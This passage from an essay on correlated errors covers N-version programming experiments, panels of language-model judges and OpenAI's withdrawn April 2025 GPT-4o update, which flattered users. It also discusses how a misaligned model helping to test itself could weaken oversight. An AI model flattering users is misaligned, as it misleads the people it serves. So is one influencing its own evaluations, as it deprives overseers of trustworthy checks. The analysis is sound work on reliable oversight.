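The company could also change what the reviewers read. Suppose it splits the nine into three groups of three, each group runs its own test, and each test misleads in 10 per cent of cases, independently of the others. The panel's accuracy rises only from 85.8 to 86.7 per cent. But a unanimous vote is now right 99.5 per cent of the time, up from 83.4, and if κ is 10, seven approvals are enough. The ceiling on accuracy for very large groups also rises, from 90 to 97.2 per cent, because at least two of the three tests must now mislead before the majority goes wrong. These gains depend on the tests failing independently, which they may not do if the model can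 recognise tests.

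## Twenty-seven programs written separately that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers had a practical reason to find out whether people who work separately make mistakes independently. In the late 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming, in which several programmers write the same program without contact, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. If the versions fail independently, Condorcet's arithmetic applies, and a few fairly good programs make a very reliable system. By the mid-1980s, engineers were using pairs of separately written programs to control the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg.

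### A million test cases

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. The programmers were twenty-seven students in graduate and senior undergraduate computer science classes, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. The program reads radar reflections, checks fifteen mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. All the students worked from the same specification, which the researchers had rewritten after they found ambiguities in it during an earlier experiment. The students could consult any textbook but were told not to discuss the project with one another.

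Every program first had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program got a different set, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran the 27 programs on one million further random cases and compared their output with that of a heavily tested reference program. Each case produced 241 yes-or-no results, and a program failed the case if any of its results differed from the reference program's.

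Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 cases, just under 1 per cent. The average was about 700 failures in a million. But on 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together:

| Programs failing on the same case | Number of cases |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Some joint failures would happen by chance even if the programs failed independently. To work out how many, let p₁ to p₂₇ be the programs' individual failure rates. Under independence, no program fails on a given case with probability

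P₀ = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₂₇).

A similar formula gives P₁, the probability that exactly one program fails, and the probability that two or more fail is then 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the observed failure rates, this predicts about 127 joint failures in a million cases, according to Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was ten times as high. The standard deviation under independence is only about 11, so the actual number was roughly 100 standard deviations above the prediction. A difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

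### What the programmers got wrong

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, assumed that they could compare the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers with limited precision, and in borderline cases the methods give different answers. Another shared fault was in a check for whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these possibilities. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did.

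The researchers mainly suggest that students who never spoke to each other made the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others for almost everybody. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Compilers and testing may also catch unusual mistakes more easily, so the mistakes left in finished programs come mostly from common misconceptions.

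Programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found apparently different logical errors that caused failures on the same inputs, because certain special cases are difficult to handle in several parts of the solution. Similarly, two reviewers who give different bad reasons for the same wrong verdict may both have erred because the case was hard.

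### Was it enough to ask a second university?

In the researchers' preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so the joint failures were not due to students at one university having taken the same classes. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and a program from Irvine failed on all of those cases. If the two had failed independently, they would probably not have failed together even once.

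The paper's tables also allow a comparison between pairs of programs from the same university and pairs from different ones. If every pair that failed on the same case is counted, so that a case on which three programs failed counts as three pairs, then pairs from different universities failed together 1,773 times, about 30 times as often as independence predicts. Pairs from the same university did so 2,777 times, about 40 times as often as predicted. A few pairs account for much of both totals, so the difference may be due to chance. Even if it is real, using programs from a second university removed only a small part of the tendency to fail together.

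### Why separate work does not make failures independent

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how this can happen. Imagine a large population of programmers who could have written the program, and let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose program would fail on input *x*. It measures how difficult the input is. Now pick two programmers at random and let them work without any contact. On a given input, both fail with probability θ(x)², because neither influences the other. Averaging over all the inputs that might come up gives

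P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the square of the average failure rate, which is how often two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative and is zero only if every input is equally hard. So if some inputs are harder than others, two programs fail together more often than independent ones would, however carefully the programmers are kept apart. In the language of the jury theorems, the programs fail independently given the input, and the input's difficulty is the common cause.

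Suppose a program receives only two inputs, one easy and one hard, equally often. 2 per cent of programmers get the easy one wrong, and 18 per cent get the hard one wrong. The average failure rate is 10 per cent, so if two programs failed independently, they would fail together 1 per cent of the time. The actual figure is ½ × 0.02² + ½ × 0.18², or 1.64 per cent.

So a low failure rate doesn't imply independence. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, a program fails on average twice in 10,000 inputs. About 99 per cent of the inputs cause no failures, and even the hardest cause only a tenth of programs to fail. If failures were independent, five versions would bring the majority's failure rate below one in a billion, but with this variation in difficulty it takes seventeen.

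Extra versions still help in that example because no input makes more than half the population fail. In another example, some inputs do, and the system is most reliable with seven versions; adding more makes it less reliable.

### Making people work differently

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, offer a way out. Eckhardt and Lee draw both programmers from one population, and so give them the same difficult inputs. But a manager could require two teams to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the formula becomes

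P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance replaces the variance and, unlike the variance, can be negative. Suppose method A fails 2 per cent of the time on the first input and 18 per cent on the second, as before, and method B does the opposite. Both methods still fail 10 per cent of the time on average. But a program from method A and a program from method B will both fail only 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.36 per cent of the time, less than the 1 per cent expected if they failed independently.

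Negative covariance may be rare in practice. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) report in *Modelling software design diversity* that Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the data from Virginia and Irvine, and a negative one only in a rather contrived experiment with deliberately inserted errors. But using different methods can help even when the covariance is positive. Because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, a mixed pair fails together no more often than an A pair and a B pair do on average.

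This guarantee applies to a system that fails only when both of its two programs fail, and it doesn't carry over to majority votes. Littlewood and colleagues note that one can construct examples where three programs written with three different, equally reliable methods do worse under majority rule than three written with the same method.

### The dispute over the experiment

Some proponents of N-version programming, especially Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, rejected the experiment. They argued that it used classroom programmers and a casual programming process, that the problem was small and the testing inadequate, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also said a later UCLA study had produced different results.

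In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The later UCLA study had counted identical faults, which were rare, but had not tested whether failures were independent. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the programmers less room to differ. A group led by NASA had since reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson, using twenty programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's.

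Knight and Leveson conceded that using students was a limitation, but noted that their critics had used students too. They also thought students might err more randomly than professionals, in which case the experiment would understate the problem. One Irvine participant had more than ten years of professional experience, and that participant's program had failures that correlated with those of a program by a Virginia student with none, though this is only one pair. Shape of Code notes that later studies with human programmers found much lower error rates, and suggests that the use of students may explain the higher rate in 1986. That may well be right, but in Eckhardt and Lee's model, programs that fail less often can still fail together.

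The evidence on testing is mixed. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* examined twenty programs and found that fewer than 12 per cent of the 61 faults were correlated, and that proper testing would easily have caught most of those. But Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. They suggest that people who write tests may overlook the same things as people who write programs.

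Both sides could agree that several versions are often better than one. In the 1986 data, the average single program failed on about 700 cases in a million, while the average majority vote of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the vote would have failed on about one. Voting therefore removed most of the failures, but a safety engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate of the vote by a factor of about 40. These figures are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

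Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI-written programs in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the initial screening. At least two of these failed together on 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Many made the same mistake of computing the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle containing them. Voting again reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Language models share much of their training data, so the result is weak evidence about human programmers.

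Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from ambiguities in the specification, but Ron and colleagues conclude that it is ambiguous about how to compare certain angles. Some faults that seem to show a shared human weakness in such experiments may therefore come from a shared document. Reviewers at an AI company also share documents, including the policy that defines a capability threshold.

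### Experts with similar schooling

Eckhardt and Lee's model applies to experts if we replace inputs with questions and let θ be the proportion of a profession that would get a question wrong. Shared training can correlate people's errors by making the same questions hard for all of them. Knight and Leveson blame the mistake about cosines on a poor understanding of numerical analysis, the study of how computers' limited precision affects calculations. If a profession's usual education leaves out a subject, its members tend to make mistakes on questions that require it, even if they went to different universities and have never met.

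For example, suppose a company asks machine-learning engineers whether a new model could help a novice grow a dangerous pathogen. In half of cases the answer depends on how well the tests drew out the model's abilities, and an engineer misses a danger 2 per cent of the time. In the other half it depends on laboratory technique, and an engineer misses a danger 18 per cent of the time. Two engineers working separately both miss a danger 1.64 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example. Suppose a microbiologist who misses 20 per cent of dangers of the first kind and 6 per cent of the second replaces one of the engineers. She misses more on average than an engineer does, 13 per cent against 10, but she and the remaining engineer both miss a danger only 0.74 per cent of the time. If one objection is enough to stop a launch, the company should prefer her to a second engineer.

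Variety justifies only a limited loss of competence. If she missed half of the first kind and 30 per cent of the second, the mixed pair would miss 3.2 per cent, and the company would do better with two engineers.

It is unclear how much the students' schooling contributed to the shared faults reported in 1986. Knight and Leveson describe the students' backgrounds as diverse. Some had degrees in subjects such as physics, biology or management science, though all had taken courses in mathematics and computer science. To protect the students' identities, Knight and Leveson don't link backgrounds to individual programs, so readers cannot check whether people with similar training made similar mistakes.

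This evidence is indirect for AI safety teams. To estimate the effect of schooling on a team's errors, a company would need to know how many members had the same degrees, fellowships or earlier jobs, and whether those members tend to be wrong about the same questions. It could learn about their backgrounds from their CVs. To find out whether they make the same errors, it would need to record each reviewer's private judgements on questions that later received a clear answer. It could then compare pairs who trained together with pairs who did not, much as the 1986 tables allow for the two universities.

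## Panels of language models: nine judges, about two effective votes

Companies rarely have records of their reviewers' separate judgements on questions with known answers, but researchers can collect such records cheaply from language models. These records are of practical use because developers often use one language model to grade another's output. Some use a panel of models that vote, hoping that models from different companies make different mistakes.

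Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main task, a model reads two short texts and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair of texts, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. The 1,000 pairs were drawn equally from those on which people largely agreed, disagreed somewhat and disagreed most.

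Individually, the models were right between 64.4 and 71.8 per cent of the time, with an average of 67.5 per cent. The answer with the most votes was right 72.0 per cent of the time, only 0.2 percentage points more often than the best model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Kohli estimates that the panel would have been right about 94 per cent of the time if the models had erred independently.

The error correlation averaged 0.391 across all pairs of models. The formula used earlier for the nine reviewers gives the panel 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. Five of these models provide 1.96 on average, and an unlimited number of similar models would provide fewer than 2.6.

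All nine models were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. With independent errors at the same average rate, one would expect about 29 items of the first kind and less than one of the second. Kohli also reports accuracy by how evenly the panel split. These are the results for items on which the models gave at most two different answers, with accuracy in per cent:

| Vote | Items | Panel's accuracy | Predicted under independence |
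| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 to 0 | 319 | 90.9 | over 99.9 |
| 8 to 1 | 178 | 78.7 | 99.9 |
| 7 to 2 | 132 | 62.9 | 99.1 |
| 6 to 3 | 144 | 64.6 | 94.4 |
| 5 to 4 | 116 | 46.6 | 72.1 |

A unanimous vote was the strongest evidence in this panel, whereas in the worked example of nine reviewers it was weaker evidence than a 7 to 2 vote. This is probably because many of the items were easy enough that almost any model got them right. Unanimous verdicts were still wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. If the models' errors were independent, the rate would be about 0.02 per cent.

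### How the baseline allows for difficulty

Some items are harder than others, and this alone makes errors coincide, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for computer programs. Kohli's baseline tries to allow for this by dividing the 1,000 items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them. For each model and group, Kohli tabulates how often the model gives each answer when, say, "contradiction" is correct. A simulation then draws nine separate votes for each item from these tables, repeats this 10,000 times, and records how often the winning answer is correct. The simulated models have the same accuracy as the real ones, confuse the same answers, and do worse on the groups where the real ones do worse.

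The real panel falls 22 percentage points short of this baseline. Item difficulty explains only 6.8 per cent of the shortfall from independence when items are sorted into three difficulty groups, and 13.5 per cent with ten groups. Kohli also shuffled each model's errors among items of similar difficulty. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so most of the original correlation comes from models failing on the same items within a difficulty group.

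However, the baseline measures difficulty by human disagreement, and different items may be hard for models. On about half of the 51 items that every model got wrong, the models labeled a contradiction where people mostly did not. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, such an item is hard for language models, even if people find it easy. The unexplained correlation therefore shows that human disagreement poorly predicts which items the models will all get wrong. It doesn't imply some further influence between the models.

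The answer key is also debatable. Of the 51 items, 36 were among the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35 per cent of people gave the panel's "wrong" answer. Some of these answers may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous text. But ambiguity can't explain everything, because the panel was worth only 2.67 votes even on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed.

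Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of 1,000 items. SNLI has the same task with different texts, AlphaNLI asks which of two explanations is more plausible, and RewardBench asks which of two chatbot responses is better. Only RewardBench lacks the 100 human labels per item. MNLI is the main dataset, and accuracy is in per cent:

| Dataset | Panel | Best single model | Predicted under independence | Effective votes |
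| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 | 1.99 |

Rewording the instructions barely changed the correlation on MNLI. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 per cent.

### Cleverer ways of counting votes

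Kohli tried two other voting rules to recover the lost accuracy, but across all four datasets neither closed more than 11 per cent of the gap to the independent prediction. The first gave more weight to models that had done well on other items, which raised accuracy on MNLI from 72.0 to 72.2 per cent. The second, a standard method called Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's error rates from the votes, without an answer key. It lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7 per cent. Dawid–Skene treats agreement as a sign of reliability, which is a mistake when the judges agree because they share an error.

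Another rule uses the measured correlations to set the weights. It closed 21 per cent of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple vote on AlphaNLI. Removing a voter sometimes worked better than reweighting. For six of the nine members, removing that member alone made the panel more accurate on MNLI. The largest gain, 1.3 percentage points, came from dropping Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors often coincided with those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

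A company may still have reason to use nine models instead of one. Kohli could identify the best model only by scoring all nine against an answer key. A company without an answer key might pick the worst model by accident, and a panel protects against this.

### What the human figures measure

For people, Kohli reports 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI, about twice the figures for models. However, Kohli treats the annotators as interchangeable, drawing ten of each item's 100 labels at random, so the figures don't track real annotators across items. The implied error correlations are about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16. If the human panels had nine members, like the model panels, instead of ten, the effective numbers would be roughly 5.5, 4.6 and 3.9.

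Labels drawn this way are independent for any given item, so their errors can be correlated only because some items divide people more than others. If the same twenty annotators had misunderstood the instructions throughout, the calculation would not detect it. The correct answer is also defined as whatever most people chose, so a mistake shared by most people would be scored as correct. Both features may make people look more independent than they are. The figures are decent evidence that strangers labelling sentences share fewer errors than these models do, but they provide little evidence about colleagues.

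### Repeated runs of one model, and models from different families

Li and Hai measured correlations among 28 models on four tasks. The models had to accept or reject factual claims, solutions to maths problems, short computer programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model judged 1,557 items four times, once with randomness turned off and three times with some randomness, for a total of 174,384 votes across all models.

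Asking the same model again was almost useless, because the latent correlation between its runs had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84. For open-weight models (those that anyone can download) from different families, the latent correlation averaged 0.58 on good cases and 0.60 on bad ones. These averages are broadly consistent with Kohli's 0.391, which is an error correlation, since a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponded to an error correlation of only 0.37 in the earlier example.

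Li and Hai also tested how much a panel gains by choosing its approval threshold instead of using majority rule. They estimated the models' error rates and correlations on half of the items and measured the loss on the other half. Loss is the false rejection rate plus κ times the false approval rate, where κ is the ratio of costs and prior probabilities introduced earlier, here ranging from 0.25 to 4. Average loss, multiplied by 100, was 60.25 under majority rule, 52.50 with thresholds that took account of costs but assumed independent errors, and 50.77 with thresholds that also took account of the correlations.

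About 82 per cent of the improvement therefore came from setting thresholds according to how bad each type of error is, and 18 per cent from modelling correlation. This is encouraging for a lab with no data on its reviewers' correlations, because it can still decide how much worse a false approval is than a false rejection. But the split may differ when false approvals are far worse than false rejections, as the example of nine reviewers with shared tests suggests.

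### Why models from different companies make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied over 350 models and measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to anybody. Still, a vote is more likely to pick a wrong answer when the mistaken votes all go to the same one than when they are scattered.

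Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often on the larger leaderboard and about 2 points more often on the smaller one. Sharing a basic architecture added about 8 points on the larger leaderboard. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures. Goel and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

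The trend appears to continue in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge 400 pairs of responses from a later version of RewardBench. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their error correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.41 effective votes. Five small open-weight models, which were right about 66 per cent of the time, had an error correlation of 0.20. Using judges from different companies helped little. Leading models from different developers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three of Google's Gemini models.

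Shared training data is an obvious possible cause of the correlated errors. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, and some of the text comes from other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, lists public information from the internet and synthetic data generated by other models among the model's training material. If a misconception is common in such text, models from several companies may learn it.

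None of these studies isolates the effect of training data, though, and other explanations are plausible. Very accurate models make few errors, and these may be concentrated on the hardest questions. Errors in the answer key could also contribute, since good models that gave the same correct answer would all be marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues tested whether training models on preferences between responses makes their errors more alike. When they trained three small models this way, the correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. When they adjusted for how difficult the small models found each item, the correlation among leading models barely changed on RewardBench. This suggests the leading models share weaknesses that the small ones do not have.

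### When voting does help

A panel can do better than its average member but worse than its best one. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave fifteen models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3 per cent of the time, almost ten points better than the average model. But four models did better than the majority, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 90.5 per cent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

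Manrique and colleagues also note that at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, and conclude that the models collectively have the knowledge to answer them but voting can't extract it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the questions have four options, and if fifteen people guessed at random, at least one would be right 98.7 per cent of the time.

Panels are sometimes more accurate than every one of their members, even when the members' errors are strongly correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judges, each a model paired with a prompt, that checks product labels in online shops. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.6 effective votes, but it was still more accurate than any single judge. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between those from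 different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

Voting among runs of a single model can help if the model reasons before it answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested teams of up to 30 runs. For models that answered directly, going from one run to 30 changed accuracy by at most one percentage point, because a vote among many runs selects the answer the model gives most often, whether or not it is right. Two models that reasoned first gained 7.2 and 2.8 points. Kohli found that reasoning made different models' errors more alike, so these gains may not extend to mixed panels.

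Fortuna and Bertalanič found that combining different models improved on the best single model for numerical estimates but not for votes. They asked five small models from different developers for rough estimates of quantities and combined the answers with a type of average. The combined estimate was off by 1.45 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 1.80 for the best single model, because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. When the same five models voted on questions with one right answer, they did 2.5 percentage points worse than their best member. A safety panel might therefore be more informative if its members gave numerical estimates instead of yes-or-no votes, provided that they don't all err in the same direction.

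One can also choose judges with different weaknesses. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that if errors are independent, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models. If errors are correlated, those models may not be the best panel. They propose building a panel one model at a time, always adding the one that provides the most new information about the correct answer. In tests on medical questions, general-knowledge questions and film reviews, this method beat picking the most accurate models. However, it requires a set of questions with known answers.

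More independence doesn't always bring more accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number of votes rose from 1.88 to 3.83, but accuracy rose only from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. The panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was 93.3 per cent accurate with only 1.41 effective votes.

### When reviewers rely on the lab's own model

These results matter for human reviewers because AI companies increasingly use their own models to help assess new ones. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had used the model extensively to debug the software used to test it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. The company acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the tests meant to measure it. It also warned that teams may accept code changes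 they don't fully understand.

Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6. It argued that its training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals and that it had found no evidence of such goals in the model. The argument about training may well be right, but the lack of evidence is less reassuring if the search partly depended on the model.

The September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. These include an automated audit of the model's behaviour. In such audits, one model usually plays the user and another grades the conversations, so a company can examine far more of them than its staff could read. The card discusses the audit's possible blind spots and includes Claude's own review of the alignment assessment. Anthropic also had a model check a draft of its August 2026 risk report.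 According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew. Mythos 5 took 24 minutes and began its review by noting its conflict of interest.

A model that grades tests or finds examples for all the reviewers is a shared cause of their errors, even if it has no bad intentions. Kim and colleagues show how a grader without an answer key can distort scores. They treated the answers of one model, the judge, as correct and marked other models against them. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, because wrong answers they shared with the judge counted as right.

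Models more accurate than the judge got scores that were too low, since they lost marks whenever they were right and the judge was wrong. This could be the more serious problem for a lab that uses an older model to grade a stronger new one, because the new model's dangerous abilities might look weaker than they are. A reliable answer key would prevent these scoring errors, but nobody has one for questions such as whether a long conversation shows signs of deception.

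If a model searches test transcripts for a dangerous behaviour and misses it 10 per cent of the time, nine reviewers who read only the examples it finds will all miss the behaviour at least 10 per cent of the time. If the nine reviewers instead search by hand and each misses it 60 per cent of the time, all nine would miss it only 1 per cent of the time, provided their misses were independent. That figure rises to 6.7 per cent if half of dangerous behaviours are easier to spot, with a 40 per cent miss rate, and half are harder, with an 80 per cent miss rate.

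In this example, nine mediocre searchers are only slightly better than one good model, but using both is much better than using either. If the model's misses are unrelated to the reviewers', the model and all nine people miss the same behaviour less than 1 per cent of the time, and adding even one reviewer who searches by hand cuts the miss rate from the model's 10 per cent to 6 per cent. In practice, people can read only a small share of the transcripts from a large audit, and behaviours a model overlooks may also be hard for people to see.

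### How far the results carry over to people

These results don't show that nine human reviewers are worth about two votes. The models mostly answered short questions with fixed options, whereas a safety reviewer may spend days on a case and can ask for more evidence. Two language models may also have learned from nearly identical text, unlike two people. But people's errors can be strongly correlated too. In the software experiments, joint failures exceeded the number expected under independence by a larger factor for Knight and Leveson's students than for Ron and colleagues' AI agents. These factors depend on how often the individual programs fail, so they don't show that people are less independent than models, but they are a reason not to assume that people are more independent.

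The results apply most directly to reviewers who consult the same model. If two colleagues separately ask it whether a test result is worrying, its answers are much like those from Li and Hai's repeated runs, whose errors were almost perfectly correlated. The colleagues' final judgements will be less correlated if they know different things and check the answer against the original data. But they may not check if they are busy and the answer sounds plausible.

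A lab could measure how much its reviewers rely on the model by giving them old cases where the correct answer is now clear and the model's summary contains a known error. If most reviewers catch the error, the model is saving them time without replacing their judgement. If nearly all of them repeat it, their agreement on new cases adds little to the model's own answer.

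## OpenAI's April 2025 ChatGPT update, which passed its tests and was withdrawn

Tests and other measurements can share errors just as reviewers can. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after the new version did well on most of the company's checks. It flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model agreeing with, praising or validating users more than it should.

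OpenAI explained the episode in a short statement in April 2025, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and in a fuller account dated 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

### What changed, and how OpenAI checked it

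OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring the answers with several reward signals, and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The model's standing instructions may also have contributed. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) quotes an OpenAI model designer who wrote that these instructions had "unintended behavior effects".

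Before the launch, the company ran four main kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked it |
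| Expert testers | How the model felt in extended use | Some said it felt slightly off |

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the update and A/B tested a handful, giving different versions to different users and comparing their reactions. Four employees said that users preferred one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH too readily prolonged conversations and validated users with over-the-top language.

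OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users had liked the model. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

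### How many votes the good results were worth

Suppose we treat each check as a vote on whether the update was fit to launch. User preferences, return rates and offline evaluations were in favour, and the expert testers' impressions were against. If each is right 70 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and fit and unfit updates are equally common, a 3 to 1 vote gives an 84.5 per cent probability that the update is fit. But if the three favourable measures always err together, they count as one vote against the testers' one, and the probability falls to 50 per cent.

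The two user measures probably erred together, because flattery raises both. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. Some participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply about it, while others discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. They rated sycophantic answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than answers that challenged them, and rated their likelihood of returning about 13 per cent higher. Adding users to an A/B test reduces random error but does not remove this bias. If we treat users' preferences as votes on whether a model flatters too much, their competence may well be below one half, in which case a larger panel is more likely to be wrong.

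The user tests also measured the kind of approval OpenAI had trained the model to win. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were both a reward signal for the update and one of the measures in OpenAI's A/B tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, relaying Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that researchers trained GPT-4o updates on millions of users' choices between pairs of answers. A/B tests measure such choices too. Choosing the users' favourite among several candidates probably made the problem worse, since more flattering versions had an advantage.

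The offline evaluations came from a different source, but none of those OpenAI used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy. A sycophantic model is about as likely as a sound one to score well in maths, so on this question the offline evaluations should count as abstentions. So should the safety evaluations, which mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made that research part of the launch process.

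### Why the testers' impressions carried separate information

The expert testers spent a lot of time talking to the model. They also knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, which discourage sycophancy. So they could notice behaviour that users enjoyed but the evaluations did not measure.

For example, suppose that one update in ten is seriously sycophantic. In A/B tests, users prefer 80 per cent of sycophantic updates to the existing version, but only 60 per cent of sound ones. Testers have reservations about 60 per cent of sycophantic updates and 20 per cent of sound ones. Among updates of either kind, the two groups' reactions are independent. The probability that an update is sycophantic is then:

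| What the company has learned | Probability of sycophancy |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| Users prefer the update | 13% |
| Testers have reservations | 25% |
| Both | 31% |

With these invented figures, the users' approval makes the testers' warning more worrying. If the model flatters people, one would expect users to love the update and experts to find it slightly off. The approval is still evidence that the update is popular, and the update may be better in other ways, but the approval isn't evidence against the testers' concern.

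But the testers' opinions were not independent. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem. If five colleagues raise the same concern after discussing it, the other four may add little to what the first one said.

### Weighting, pressure and hindsight

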